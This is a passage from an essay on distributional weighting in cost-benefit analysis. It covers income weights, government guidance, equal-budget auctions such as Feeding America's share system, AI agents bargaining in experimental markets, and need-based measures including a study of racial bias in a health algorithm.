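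The separation is sensible, but the evidence on η makes it hard to maintain. Tax rates may be steep because voters think an extra pound does less for the rich, or because they think the poor deserve priority, and an estimate based on tax rates combines the two. Freeman and Groom accept this and describe their η of 1.25 as a value for society to adopt, not a measurement of one person's preferences. Leaving out priority for the poor is also a moral position, since it treats a gain to someone in misery as no more urgent than an equal gain to someone who is thriving. Acland and Greenberg can reply that their method at least makes it easy to see where that position enters the analysis.

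### Measuring in something other than money

Fleurbaey and Hammitt suggest that analysts could also correct for income by changing the unit they measure gains in, which economists call the numeraire. Money is the usual choice, but in principle analysts could ask how many hours of free time or months of good health a person would give up for a benefit, and add up those amounts.

Suppose Ana and Ben each work 2,000 hours a year, so she earns £50 an hour and he earns £10. If they can choose their hours freely, Ana's £500 is worth 10 hours to her and Ben's £200 is worth 20 hours to him. Ben's gain is larger when measured in hours, even though the analyst has applied no weights and has not estimated η. The ratio between their gains is the same as with income weights at η = 1, because they work the same number of hours and their wages are therefore proportional to their incomes.

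The ranking can therefore change with the unit, even when the people and their preferences stay the same. This supports Fleurbaey and Hammitt's warning that an unweighted total in money isn't neutral. Medin, Nyborg and Bateman's second assumption, that an environmental benefit raises everyone's wellbeing equally, amounts to using the environmental good as the unit.

But the value of an hour also varies from person to person. An hour may matter a lot to Ben if he cares for a parent after work, and little to a retired person with empty afternoons. Adding up hours means treating those hours as equal, just as adding up pounds means treating everyone's pounds as equal. Changing the unit avoids the argument about η, but the designer then has to explain why the new unit is worth the same to everybody.

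### Weights in British government

In *The Green Book*, HM Treasury gives British officials this formula for a group's weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

Officials first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, because the same income has to support more people in a larger family. They must show weighted figures beside unweighted ones. The February 2026 edition keeps the exponent of 1.3 from the 2022 edition. If the national median were £50,000, Ana's £500 would count as £203 and Ben's £200 as £658.

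The Treasury uses a different value, 1.0, when it compares benefits at different dates. In that setting, the elasticity reflects the idea that people will be richer in future and will get less from an extra pound. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the standard discount rate is

1.5% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%,

where 2.0% is the expected growth in consumption per person. The guidance takes 1.0 from the Treasury's 2003 manual and gives no reason for preferring it to the higher estimates it lists. The choice has a large effect on long projects. With 1.3, the discount rate would be 4.1%, and a benefit of £1,000 in 30 years would be worth about £300 today instead of £356.

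Someone could defend using two values because comparing Ana with Ben differs from comparing an average person today with an average person in 2056, and a person could care more about one kind of inequality than the other. Freeman and Groom accept that the two kinds differ in principle, but recommend 1.25 for both because a single value is simpler and avoids an unexplained inconsistency. They describe this as a convention, not a finding that the two kinds of inequality are equally bad.

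They also think the Treasury's weights are too low for some of the poorest people. In a simulation of British incomes with the exponent at 1.3, the Treasury's formula gave the poorest fifth a weight of 2.72. Comparing the group with the national mean, as the discount rate does, raised it to 3.44. Calculating a weight for each person and averaging them raised it further, to 4.08, because the very poorest have much higher weights than the typical member of the group. An analyst who uses one weight for a broad income band can therefore give too little weight to the people near the bottom of it.

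In the Department for Transport's *Distribution Incidence Research* (2026), consultants from Systra and researchers from Leeds found the arguments for weights persuasive but the practical obstacles serious. Few British transport models divide travellers by income, and survey data on incomes are too coarse for the detailed journeys the models describe. It is also hard to know who ends up with the benefit. Suppose a faster bus is worth £200 a year to Ben, and his landlord responds by raising the rent by £200. With η = 1, an analyst who looked only at the bus passengers would count the benefit as £500. If the landlord earns as much as Ana, it should count as £100.

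The researchers would ideally use models that trace benefits through to wages, prices and rents, but they expect these to take years to develop. In the meantime, they would weight travellers by income group. The department had been working on an easier method, which gives each type of journey an average weight based on its mode of transport, purpose and length. The researchers object that incomes probably vary more within a type of journey than within an income group, so this method would hide the income differences that the weights are meant to correct. An AI allocator that guessed people's incomes from their postcodes would have a similar weakness, because Ben would get Ana's weight if he rented a room on her street.

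### The American weights and their critics

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation for the White House, recommended income weights in its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies. The final version set η at 1.4 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Agencies could choose whether to use weights, pick a different η for a particular rule, and treat the weighted result as their main estimate, but they still had to publish an unweighted one. The circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024. In February 2025, under the Trump administration, the office withdrew it and brought back the 2003 version, which has no income weights.

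The weights had met strong opposition from economists, including all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis. One complaint was that a formula in a footnote gave little idea of how steep the weights would be. If the median household income is $75,000, a dollar counts as about $4.70 for a household earning $25,000, 10 cents for one earning $400,000 and less than 3 cents for one earning $1 million.

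Critics also questioned where the 1.4 came from. The office said it had relied on the most complete and recent survey of the research, but critics said nobody could reproduce the calculation. More fundamentally, they argued that the weights reflected one administration's social welfare function, not one Americans had agreed on. They wanted agencies to report who gains and who loses instead, and let politicians decide whether to favour a group.

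That would meet Acland and Greenberg's demand that moral judgments be visible, but the main figure would still be in unweighted money. Americans have not agreed on η = 0 either, which treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. If lack of consensus rules out η = 1.4, it also counts against η = 0, unless the unweighted total is presented only as a Kaldor-Hicks test.

Critics also find it perverse that weighting can make protecting a more expensive house less valuable. Suppose that Ana and Ben each own a house worth a year's income. With η = 1.4 and a reference income of £50,000, losing Ana's £100,000 house counts as a loss of about £38,000, while losing Ben's £20,000 house counts as a loss of about £72,000. Any η above 1 has this effect, because it implies that losing the same share of income hurts a poorer person more. The result is a good reason to examine η carefully, but it is not a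 contradiction.

The critics have a stronger argument when they compare weighting with giving people cash, as Harberger does. Protecting Ben's house could cost up to £72,000, but he would be better off with £30,000 in cash. The argument about taxes includes whether the government would actually give him the cash, as well as the economist Nathaniel Hendren's proposal to base weights on the cost of redistributing money through taxes.

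Acland set out in November 2025 to answer a more practical doubt, that agencies lack the data and the time to use weights. He had worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal of rules. His method doesn't require anyone to know how much each person gains in dollars. An analyst finds a sample of people like those affected, and something that rises in proportion to the effect on each of them, such as how much of a product they buy. If Ana buys one unit and Ben buys three, and their weights are 0.5 and 2.5, the average weight on a price rise is

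(1 × 0.5 + 3 × 2.5) ÷ 4 = 2.

The analyst then multiplies the total cost by 2. For a proposed rule on heat at work, Acland built a sample from census data on workers' jobs, industries and states. He used an AI tool to write the code for collecting weather data, which took about two hours.

He also corrects for errors that would exaggerate the weights. Official income figures often leave out taxes and benefits, which makes poor households look poorer and rich ones richer than they are. He limits weights to between 0.2 and 5 so that a few very poor people can't dominate a result. About 85% of American households fall within that range without adjustment. He admits that the limits are arbitrary and asks analysts to agree on a common set.

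His results are less predictable than either side might expect:

- **Heat at work.** The workers who would benefit turned out to have household incomes close to the middle, and so did many of the people who would bear the cost. Weighting raised the ratio of benefits to costs only from 1.18 to 1.29.
- **Talc products.** The consumers who would pay most for a safety rule were poorer than those who would benefit most. The average weight was 1.96 on their costs and 1.40 on their benefits, so weighting made the rule look worse for consumers.
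- **Preschool teachers' pay.** Teachers in Head Start, a federal programme for poorer families, often live with people who earn much more than they do. Their average weight was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the taxpayers who would fund their pay rise.

Before weighting, the teachers' pay rule had benefits of $1.18 billion and costs of $1.89 billion. Acland reports that weighting makes the two roughly equal. But the weights he gives for teachers and taxpayers put the benefits at about $840 million and the costs at about $960 million, so the costs would still exceed the benefits unless the children also gained. Gains to the children seem likely to matter, since their families had an average weight above 4.

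These cases show that a capable analyst can calculate weights for real policies with existing data. They don't resolve critics' objections to the social welfare function behind the weights, because a weighted total can be easy to calculate and still depend on a judgment that many people reject.

### One value for every life

Governments have long used a different kind of weight when they put a price on safety. The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would together pay to reduce their risks enough to prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay £200 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the value is £2 million. It is a price for small reductions in risk, not for any particular person's life.

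Suppose that someone on £50,000 would pay £200, and that willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income. Ana would pay £400 and Ben £80, which values preventing a death at £4 million for people like Ana and £800,000 for people like Ben. An agency that used these figures would spend five times as much to prevent a death in Ana's group as in Ben's. American agencies instead use a single average, currently around $12 million. In the example, using an average of £2 million halves Ana's figure and multiplies Ben's by 2.5. These factors are the income weights for η = 1, so an agency that also applied the weights would correct for income twice, giving £1 million for Ana and £5 million for Ben.

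The 2023 circular therefore told agencies not to weight the value of preventing deaths. The reasoning works if willingness to pay for safety rises with income to the same power, η, as the weights fall. The circular assumed both powers were 1.4. Critics replied that most studies of American workers' pay put the power for safety between 0.5 and 0.7. If it is 0.6 and η is 1.4, consistent weighting would count a reduction in Ben's risk 3.6 times as much as the same reduction in Ana's. Few people would accept that, and the critics concluded that the weights fell too steeply with income.

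The simplest economic model suggests that something else has gone wrong. If being alive gives a person utility u(y), a small reduction in risk, Δp, is worth

m = Δp × u(y) ÷ u′(y).

Weighting this by u′(y) leaves Δp × u(y), which is higher for Ana because her larger income makes her life go better. On this model, willingness to pay for safety must rise with income at least as fast as the marginal utility of income falls, so the estimates of 0.6 and 1.4 cannot both be right. One may be wrong, or the model may omit something important, such as the wish to provide for a family after death. Either way, a welfare total doesn't explain why Ana's and Ben's lives should count equally. Most people who favour a single value do so because they believe in equal treatment, whatever the utility formula implies.

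A single value can also harm the people it seems to favour. Suppose a safety rule cuts Ana's and Ben's risks by 1 in 10,000 and adds £150 to what each of them pays for a car. An agency that uses the average value counts a benefit of £200 each, or £400 in total, against a cost of £300, so it approves the rule. But Ben would have paid only £80 for the lower risk, so he is £70 worse off by his own estimate, while Ana is £250 better off. With η = 1, his loss counts as £175 and her gain as £125, so the agency would reject the rule.

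The agency went wrong by using an average that in effect weights the benefits, while leaving the costs unweighted. If it had weighted the costs too, they would have come to £450, and it would have rejected the rule.

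## The case for giving everyone an equal budget

Income weights correct offers after people make them, so someone has to choose η and find out what everyone earns. An equal budget makes the correction before the bidding starts, because Ana and Ben get the same amount of the special currency whatever their salaries.

The best-known argument for giving everyone an equal budget comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In 1981 he imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who want to divide its resources fairly. He proposed a standard he called the envy test, which is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*. A division passes if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own.

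That test alone is too easy to pass. If every survivor got an identical crate of eggs, nobody would envy anybody, but a survivor who hates eggs would have good reason to complain. Dworkin therefore added an auction. An auctioneer gives everyone the same number of clamshells, divides the island's resources into lots and sets a price in shells for each lot. The survivors say what they would buy, and the auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer.

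The outcome necessarily passes the envy test. Ben can't prefer Ana's bundle to his own, because he had enough shells to buy it at the same prices and chose something else. The same reasoning applies to every pair of survivors, and it requires no comparison of their wellbeing.

Shares of equal value can look very unequal. In an example from *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, a tiny apartment in Manhattan could be worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming because so many people want to live there. Someone with expensive tastes will therefore get less of what they want. Dworkin thought this was right, since giving them more would ignore what everyone else has to go without.

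### What Ana and Ben would bid

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 1,000 tokens to spend on many different things. If each bids in proportion to the share of their income that the benefit is worth to them, Ana bids 5 tokens (0.5%) and Ben bids 10 (1%). Ben then outbids Ana two to one, whereas she outbid him five to two in pounds.

The new ratio is the same as the ratio of their utility gains at η = 1, but it depends on how they would otherwise use their tokens. The most a person should bid for a small benefit is

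b = Δu ÷ λ,

where λ is now the utility they would get from spending one more token on something else. Ben's 10 tokens show a larger gain than Ana's 5 only if λ is about the same for both. If Ana wanted almost nothing else that tokens could buy, she might bid 300 for a benefit that did her half as much good as Ben's did him. An equal budget gives people an equal say over the whole set of things on offer, much as rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range would. It doesn't guarantee that each thing goes to the person who gains most from it.

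Equal budgets also require enough things to bid for. If the benefit is the only item, Ana and Ben will both bid all 1,000 tokens, because leftover tokens are worthless. At any price up to 1,000 they both want it, and at any higher price neither can afford it. Segal-Halevi's *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes* uses two people and a single item to show that equal budgets may leave no price at which demand matches supply. *Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) adds that there may be no envy-free outcome in this case either, since whoever misses out would want to swap. An allocator with one clinic appointment to give away would learn nothing from such bids and could just as well choose at random.

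### Food banks with their own currency

The American nonprofit Feeding America distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Since 2005, it has run an auction with a special currency. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017), written by an economist who helped design the auction, describes how it came about.

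Feeding America used to offer each truckload of food to the food bank at the head of a queue. A food bank moved up the queue if it had received little food compared with its "Goal Factor", which is roughly the number of poor people in its area. This shared out the food evenly by weight, but Feeding America didn't know what each food bank already had. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when it already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank that refused a load lost its place in the queue as if it had accepted.

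Bids in dollars would have shown which food each food bank wanted, but they would have favoured food banks in wealthy areas and those with good fundraisers. The designers of Feeding America's auction therefore created a currency called shares, which food banks can't exchange for real money. Food banks submit sealed bids twice a day, and the highest bidder for a truckload pays what it bid. Overnight, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares in proportion to each food bank's Goal Factor, a measure of need, so budgets are roughly equal per person in need, not per food bank.

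John Arnold, a food bank director on the design committee, had told Prendergast that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets. He became one of the system's keenest users and concentrated on the cheaper food, which was plentiful because prices in shares varied enormously. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, though the old system had treated all pounds as equal. Food banks with generous local donors bought cereal and pasta and left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Food banks that bought mostly cheap food got 66% more of it than under the old queue, and 10% more expensive food.

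*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022) later estimated that the change had raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks acquired 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. *Choice by Design* (Altmann) used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate the old queue. It found that the auctions did as much good as 32.7% more food would have, and that on average 87.9% of food banks were better off.

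Altmann also attributes about 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48% to offering the loads in batches, so that food banks could see everything available that day before choosing. Some of the success may therefore have had little to do with a special currency. These studies also compare the auctions with a queue that collected little information about what food banks wanted. They are good evidence that a special currency can work, but they don't compare it with money bids that have income weights.

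Food banks still use the system, and they can still lose bids for things they badly need. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank trying to get baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted the usual supply. A New York food bank won the truckload for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had. Food banks that serve more people in need get more shares, so they can outbid a smaller food bank for a single truckload even if its clients need it just as much. Feeding America lets smaller food banks borrow shares and bid jointly to reduce this disadvantage. In Prendergast's data for 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids used credit.

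Prendergast credits much of the success to two unusual conditions. More than a million pounds of food arrive every day, and the food banks take part year after year, so a food bank that loses a bid today can save its shares for something similar later. This wouldn't work for a patient who needs an operation this month and can't wait for a better price.

### Points for courses and credits for votes

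Many universities also give students equal budgets, in the form of points to divide among the courses they want. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) notes that students waste points by overbidding. A student who bids 400 points on a course that 50 would have secured has 350 fewer for other courses, and a classmate who is better at guessing how much to bid will get a better timetable from the same budget.

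In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, Budish (2011) proposed a method that removes most of the guessing. Students report which timetables they prefer, and a computer sets a price for each course and buys each student the best timetable they can afford. The budgets are very slightly unequal. In the notation of *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022), each lies between 1 and 1 + β, where β can be tiny. This breaks ties like the one between Ana and Ben, because a student with 1,001 tokens can afford a last seat that is slightly too expensive for a student with 1,000.

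Even then, no set of prices may fill every course exactly. Budish proved that some prices always come close. To measure the error, add up the squares of the surplus or missing students in each course and take the square root. It need be no more than

√(σm) ÷ 2,

where m is the number of courses and σ is either m or twice the most courses a student can take, whichever is smaller. For 50 courses and up to five per student, the limit is about 11, whether the university has 500 students or 50,000.

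The method is demanding for students, since there are more than two million ways to choose five courses from 50. It also doesn't account for priority. A final-year student who needs a course to graduate has nearly the same budget as a first-year student who is just curious about it.

Quadratic voting applies an equal budget to decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to build a park. Each voter gets, say, 100 credits to spread over several questions, and casting n votes on a question costs n² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten cost all 100. Suppose each vote raises the chance of the outcome a person wants by p, and that outcome would add Δu to their utility. Each vote is then worth p × Δu to them, while the nth vote costs about 2n credits. They should stop when the two are equal, which gives

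n = (p × Δu) ÷ 2λ.

The number of votes a person casts on a question is therefore proportional to how much they care about it relative to the other questions on the ballot. If λ is the same for Ana and Ben, and the stakes are those of the original example, Ben casts twice as many votes as Ana.

The economists Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl analysed a version in which voters pay with real money. That changes the meaning of λ, which becomes the marginal utility of income, y^(−η). The formula turns into

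n = (p ÷ 2) × y^η × Δu,

and the last two factors are willingness to pay. Ana now casts five votes for every two of Ben's. Squaring the cost does make her pay 6.25 times as much as he does for 2.5 times the votes. But the votes themselves have exactly the same wealth weighting as a total in pounds.

### The same starting currency for every agent

Krier's AI agents bargained with their users' own money, and Ben's agent had only £2 to offer for clean air. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests giving each user's agent the same starting amount of a special currency, following Dworkin. The agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue of tasks. If two users wanted the same holiday accommodation, one agent could give way in return for some of the other's currency and spend it later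 on something its user cared about more. In a market like this, Ana and Ben would bid about the same for clean air if the fumes did them the same harm and they had equally good other uses for the currency.

Tomašev and colleagues name several weaknesses. Equal budgets may not give users equal power, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or make better use of what it wins. The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one to bid for them. If people can exchange the currency for ordinary money, someone has to regulate the exchange. People could also open extra accounts to collect extra budgets, so the researchers suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human.

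An experiment at the AI company Anthropic gives some idea of how much the first weakness matters. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Everyone had $100 to spend. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then haggled on the employees' behalf without checking back with them.

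Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees learned of this difference only at the end. They exchanged goods based on only one all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

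In the mixed markets, people made about 2.07 more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the estimates could overstate the price gaps if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

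The employees hardly noticed, giving Opus's deals an average fairness score of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, but if those who did worse had felt badly treated, the fairness scores would probably have shown it.

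Paying $2.45 extra on a $20 item is like having about 11% less to spend. That matters over hundreds of purchases, but it is much smaller than a fivefold difference in income. If a weak agent cut the value of Ben's 10-token bid by 11%, the bid would still be worth 8.9 tokens and beat Ana's 5. The loss from a weak agent could be larger in a more competitive market, since these were colleagues trading cheap belongings and Anthropic had not tried to make the market especially competitive.

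Anthropic cites two other studies from 2025. In one, Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models negotiate better. In the other, Imas, Lee and Misra found that an agent's performance depends on its user's demographic characteristics and on how the user instructs it. Anthropic saw no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively, so the evidence on instructions is mixed. If Imas and colleagues are right, some people would still get better results even if everyone had the same model.

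The rules of the auction can reduce the advantage of a clever agent. When the winner pays their own bid, Ben's agent should try to guess Ana's bid and go just above it, so a better guesser saves more tokens. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, Ben's agent can just bid 10, and Ben pays 5. Prendergast argued for this rule at Feeding America, but the rest of the committee preferred paying what you bid because it was clearer. The committee did choose sealed bids, partly so that large food banks with staff to spare couldn't wait until the last minute and outbid small ones.

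### Selling tokens and staying out

An equal budget of tokens stops wealth from affecting the result only if people can't buy more tokens. If tokens sell for £1 each, spending one means giving up £1. Ana will then bid up to 500 tokens for the benefit and Ben up to 200, so Ana wins, as she did when they bid in pounds.

Ben might welcome the chance to sell his 1,000 tokens. He would get £1,000, which is 5% of his income, and he may have better uses for the money than anything the tokens could buy. This is Hanson's argument for deals again, and it is strong when the goods are ordinary. But the equal budget has then become a cash grant, and an allocator learns nothing more from the bids than it would from offers in pounds. The sale also defeats the purpose of the equal budget if the aim was to keep Ana's wealth from determining who gets computing time or a vote.

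Banning sales is easier in some markets than others. An allocator can attach a clinic appointment to a named patient, but Ana could pay Ben to win computing time and run her job on it. AI agents that make deals for pennies would make such arrangements much easier. Even at Feeding America, where food banks can't buy shares with dollars, they can earn them by selling food they received from other donors, so a food bank with generous neighbours can add to its budget. These sales came to about 12 million pounds of food a year out of roughly 300 million, and Prendergast counts them as a benefit because they brought in more food.

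If 1,000 residents get equal budgets and 400 never bid, the other 600 divide everything among themselves at lower prices. At Feeding America, this helped needier food banks, because those that left shares unspent tended to have plenty of food. In a market where AI agents bid for people, the people who don't bid are more likely to be those with a poor agent or none. Krier's vouchers for a basic agent would help some of them. Others may not want a machine to bid for them, and a default agent would have to guess their preferences. Feeding America offered to bid on behalf of food banks that found the process intimidating, but none took up the offer except to cover a director's holiday.

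### Unequal needs

The case for equal budgets is weakest when some people need more than others. Suppose Ben has a disability, and the care he needs takes 600 of his 1,000 tokens. He has 400 left for everything else, so he bids only 4 tokens for the benefit that was worth 10 to him before, and Ana wins with 5. The same thing happens if they both need the care but Ana pays for hers in pounds, because her wealth lets her save her tokens even though it can't buy more.

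Dworkin accepted that giving everyone the same number of shells would be unfair to someone born with a disability, and his remedy was hypothetical insurance. He asked how much cover the average person would buy if everyone faced the same risk of disability, and proposed collecting those premiums through taxes and paying out to people who have the disability. If one person in ten needs care costing 600 tokens, full cover costs each person 60. Everyone then has 940 tokens left after care, and Ben again outbids Ana two to one.

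| | Ana bids | Ben bids |
|---|---|---|
| In pounds | £500 | £200 |
| Equal budgets, no special needs | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Ben pays for his own care | 5 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Insurance pays for Ben's care | 4.7 tokens | 9.4 tokens |

But the average person might not choose full cover. If they would insure for only 300 tokens, Ben has to find the other 300 himself. Pomona College's notes raise this objection, and question whether a society treats a disabled person's life as equally important if it leaves them short of food or housing. They also question how insurance that nobody bought can make people responsible for the result. Dworkin himself had raised much the same objection to Posner's argument from consent.

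The economist John Roemer raised a more technical problem in 1985. He listed four modest requirements for a scheme of this kind. It should not leave everyone worse off than some alternative would, make anyone worse off when resources increase, give different resources to people with the same preferences and abilities, or harm the people it is meant to help. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roemer showed that no scheme within Dworkin's framework meets all four. A designer using hypothetical insurance therefore has to decide which requirement to give up.

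Feeding America used a simpler method and gave more shares to food banks with more need. Its formula counts people below the poverty line and in two income bands just above it, and adjusts for how often each group uses food banks. The designers also set up a committee to hear appeals from food banks whose needs the formula had missed, but none had appealed by the time of Prendergast's 2017 account. A formula like this is much harder to write for individuals, because someone would have to decide how many extra tokens Ben should get for his disability, which can't be determined from his bids.

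## The case for measuring need, wellbeing or votes instead of money

Feeding America counts poor people to set each food bank's budget, then lets the food banks bid for food. An allocator could drop the bidding and allocate by need, by expected gains in health or life satisfaction, or by a vote. Some people favour this because they think money should not decide who gets certain goods, even if everyone had the same income. Others object only that money is an inaccurate measure, and expect a direct one to do better.

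### Goods that money should not decide

*On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand, 2003) describes the economist James Tobin's plan to reduce poverty through means-tested payments, which would not interfere with prices. Tobin also wanted people to get equal shares of life's essentials outside the market, and he called this concern for particular goods "specific egalitarianism". It goes further than income weights. With η = 1, Ana would still get a clinic appointment ahead of Ben if she offered more than five times as much as he did, whereas a specific egalitarian would ignore both offers.

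In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990), Anderson tried to explain what separates ordinary commodities from things whose sale people dispute, such as blood and kidneys. A price puts goods on one scale, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on markets, she thinks a society has to make room for goods that people value in different ways.

Michael Walzer divides society into spheres, each with its own principle for distributing goods, and would keep money in its own sphere. "The morality of the bazaar belongs in the bazaar," he wrote in 1983. On his view, Ana's higher income may buy her a better car than Ben's, but it shouldn't get her a shorter wait at the clinic or a bigger say in an election. He thinks the right principle for distributing a good depends on what that good means to the people who share it.

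Ronald Dworkin, who devised the clamshell auction, doubted that people share such meanings. In an exchange with Walzer in The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that even those who want some medical care for everyone disagree about whether it should include elective surgery or heart transplants. Walzer replied that his society already valued medical care highly and already paid for some people's care out of common funds, so it should treat everyone more equally. That argument is reasonable for a service with a long public history, but it gives a designer little help with something new, such as computing time, which has no settled meaning.

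Waldron argues in *Money and Complex Equality* (1995) that Walzer misunderstands money and is wrong to sort goods mainly by whether money can buy them. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski add that what a sale symbolizes varies between cultures, so symbolism alone can't make the sale wrong.

In passages that Jollimore quotes in *Troy Jollimore on Markets and Morality*, Debra Satz argues that some markets undermine the conditions people need to relate to one another as equals, a reason that doesn't depend on symbols. She worries about a desperately poor person who sells something at a fire-sale price. The sale may leave him better off, but he accepts it only because of his circumstances. Krier's farmer, who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash, is in this position. Satz also warns that a ban can push a trade onto the black market. A ban by itself would also leave the farmer as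 short of cash as before.

*At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (Sagoff, 1981) begins in Lewiston, New York, near a site where the federal government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. At a conference, parents described their terror on learning that local children had leukaemia, and officials told them their fears were groundless. Sagoff thinks an economist who asked what the parents would pay to have the waste removed would be asking the wrong question, because people judge such matters as citizens, by their ethical and political values, and not as consumers with preferences to satisfy. An AI system that learned from spending would record a weekly shopper at a new retail park as a supporter of it, even if he believed the council should never have allowed it on a nature reserve.

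Lewiston's residents were well off and could have offered large sums. Sagoff's objection would apply even if everyone had the same income, so neither income weights nor equal budgets would resolve it.

Economists object to paternalism, and Raymond Kopp traces the dispute to this objection in Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*. He thinks economists and philosophers could agree on a list of things that make a life go well, but disagree about how much each one counts. If experts decide what citizens ought to value, Ben may have less influence than he had with £200. A vote avoids this danger because Ben can speak for himself.

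### What to count instead

Each alternative to money has its own unit, and treats that unit as equally important whoever receives it:

| Measure | What counts equally | Facts the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Years of healthy life | A year in full health | How long the benefit lasts, and how far the illness falls short of full health |
| Years of life satisfaction | One point on a 0–10 scale for one year | How much the benefit changes people's answers |
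| Need score | One point on the score | Each person's circumstances, and how many points each deserves |
| One person, one vote | One person | Who is entitled to vote |

Health economists call the first unit a quality-adjusted life year. Two years at half of full health count as much as one year at full health.

Suppose the benefit that Ana and Ben want is a medical treatment. It would give Ana 0.01 years of healthy life, or about four days, and Ben 0.02 years, or about a week. Their offers of £500 and £200 work out at £50,000 per healthy year for Ana and £10,000 for Ben. Ranking them by health gained instead of money offered would put Ben ahead of Ana.

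The choice of unit can also determine whether a treatment is worth providing at all. Hammitt (2020) shows this with two groups of people in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*. Suppose either treatment costs £300, and Ana and Ben each pay half through their taxes. To Ana, £150 is worth 0.003 healthy years, and to Ben it is worth 0.015, so the £300 is worth 0.018 healthy years to them in total.

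| | Net gain in pounds | Net gain in years of healthy life |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Ana | +£200 | −0.008 |
| Treat Ben | −£100 | +0.002 |

Only Ana's treatment is worthwhile when measured in pounds, and only Ben's is when measured in health. The two measures conflict because people can't trade health with one another. If they could, Ben would sell some to Ana until they both put the same price on it.

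A hospital with a fixed budget can compare how much health each treatment provides for its cost, without putting a monetary value on health. But it still has to judge how much worse a year with chronic pain is than a year without it. This method also tends to favour younger patients, who have more years to gain, and it can't compare a hearing aid with a better bus service.

Life satisfaction can cover both. Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and analysts multiply the change in their answers by the number of years it lasts. But small benefits barely affect the answers. If doubling someone's income adds 0.2 points, a benefit worth 1% of Ben's income would add about 0.003 points for a year, and Ana's benefit would add half as much. If answers typically vary by about two points from person to person, a trial would need more than seven million people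 in each group to detect Ben's gain reliably.

Life satisfaction works better as a measure for the flat. Ben would give up half his income for it, which corresponds to 0.2 points of life satisfaction, and a trial with about 1,600 people in each group could detect that. The measure is therefore better suited to housing or unemployment than to the thousands of small choices a recommender makes.

Voting requires the fewest facts, but if Ana and Ben each vote for themselves, the result is a tie. It works better for shared decisions, such as which treatments a clinic should offer.

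### An algorithm that took cost for need

Need scores appeal to hospitals because a computer can calculate them from existing records. The best-known study of how they can go wrong, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial product that American health systems used to find patients for programmes offering extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year.

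The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

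At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

The algorithm's developers trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did this well. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

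The study compared patients by race, not income, so it doesn't measure wealth weighting directly. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues still give poverty as one of two likely explanations, since poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. The other is race itself, through discrimination or Black patients' lower trust in the health system. If Ana and Ben are equally ill but Ben misses appointments because he can't take time off work, Ana's higher bills will make her look needier.

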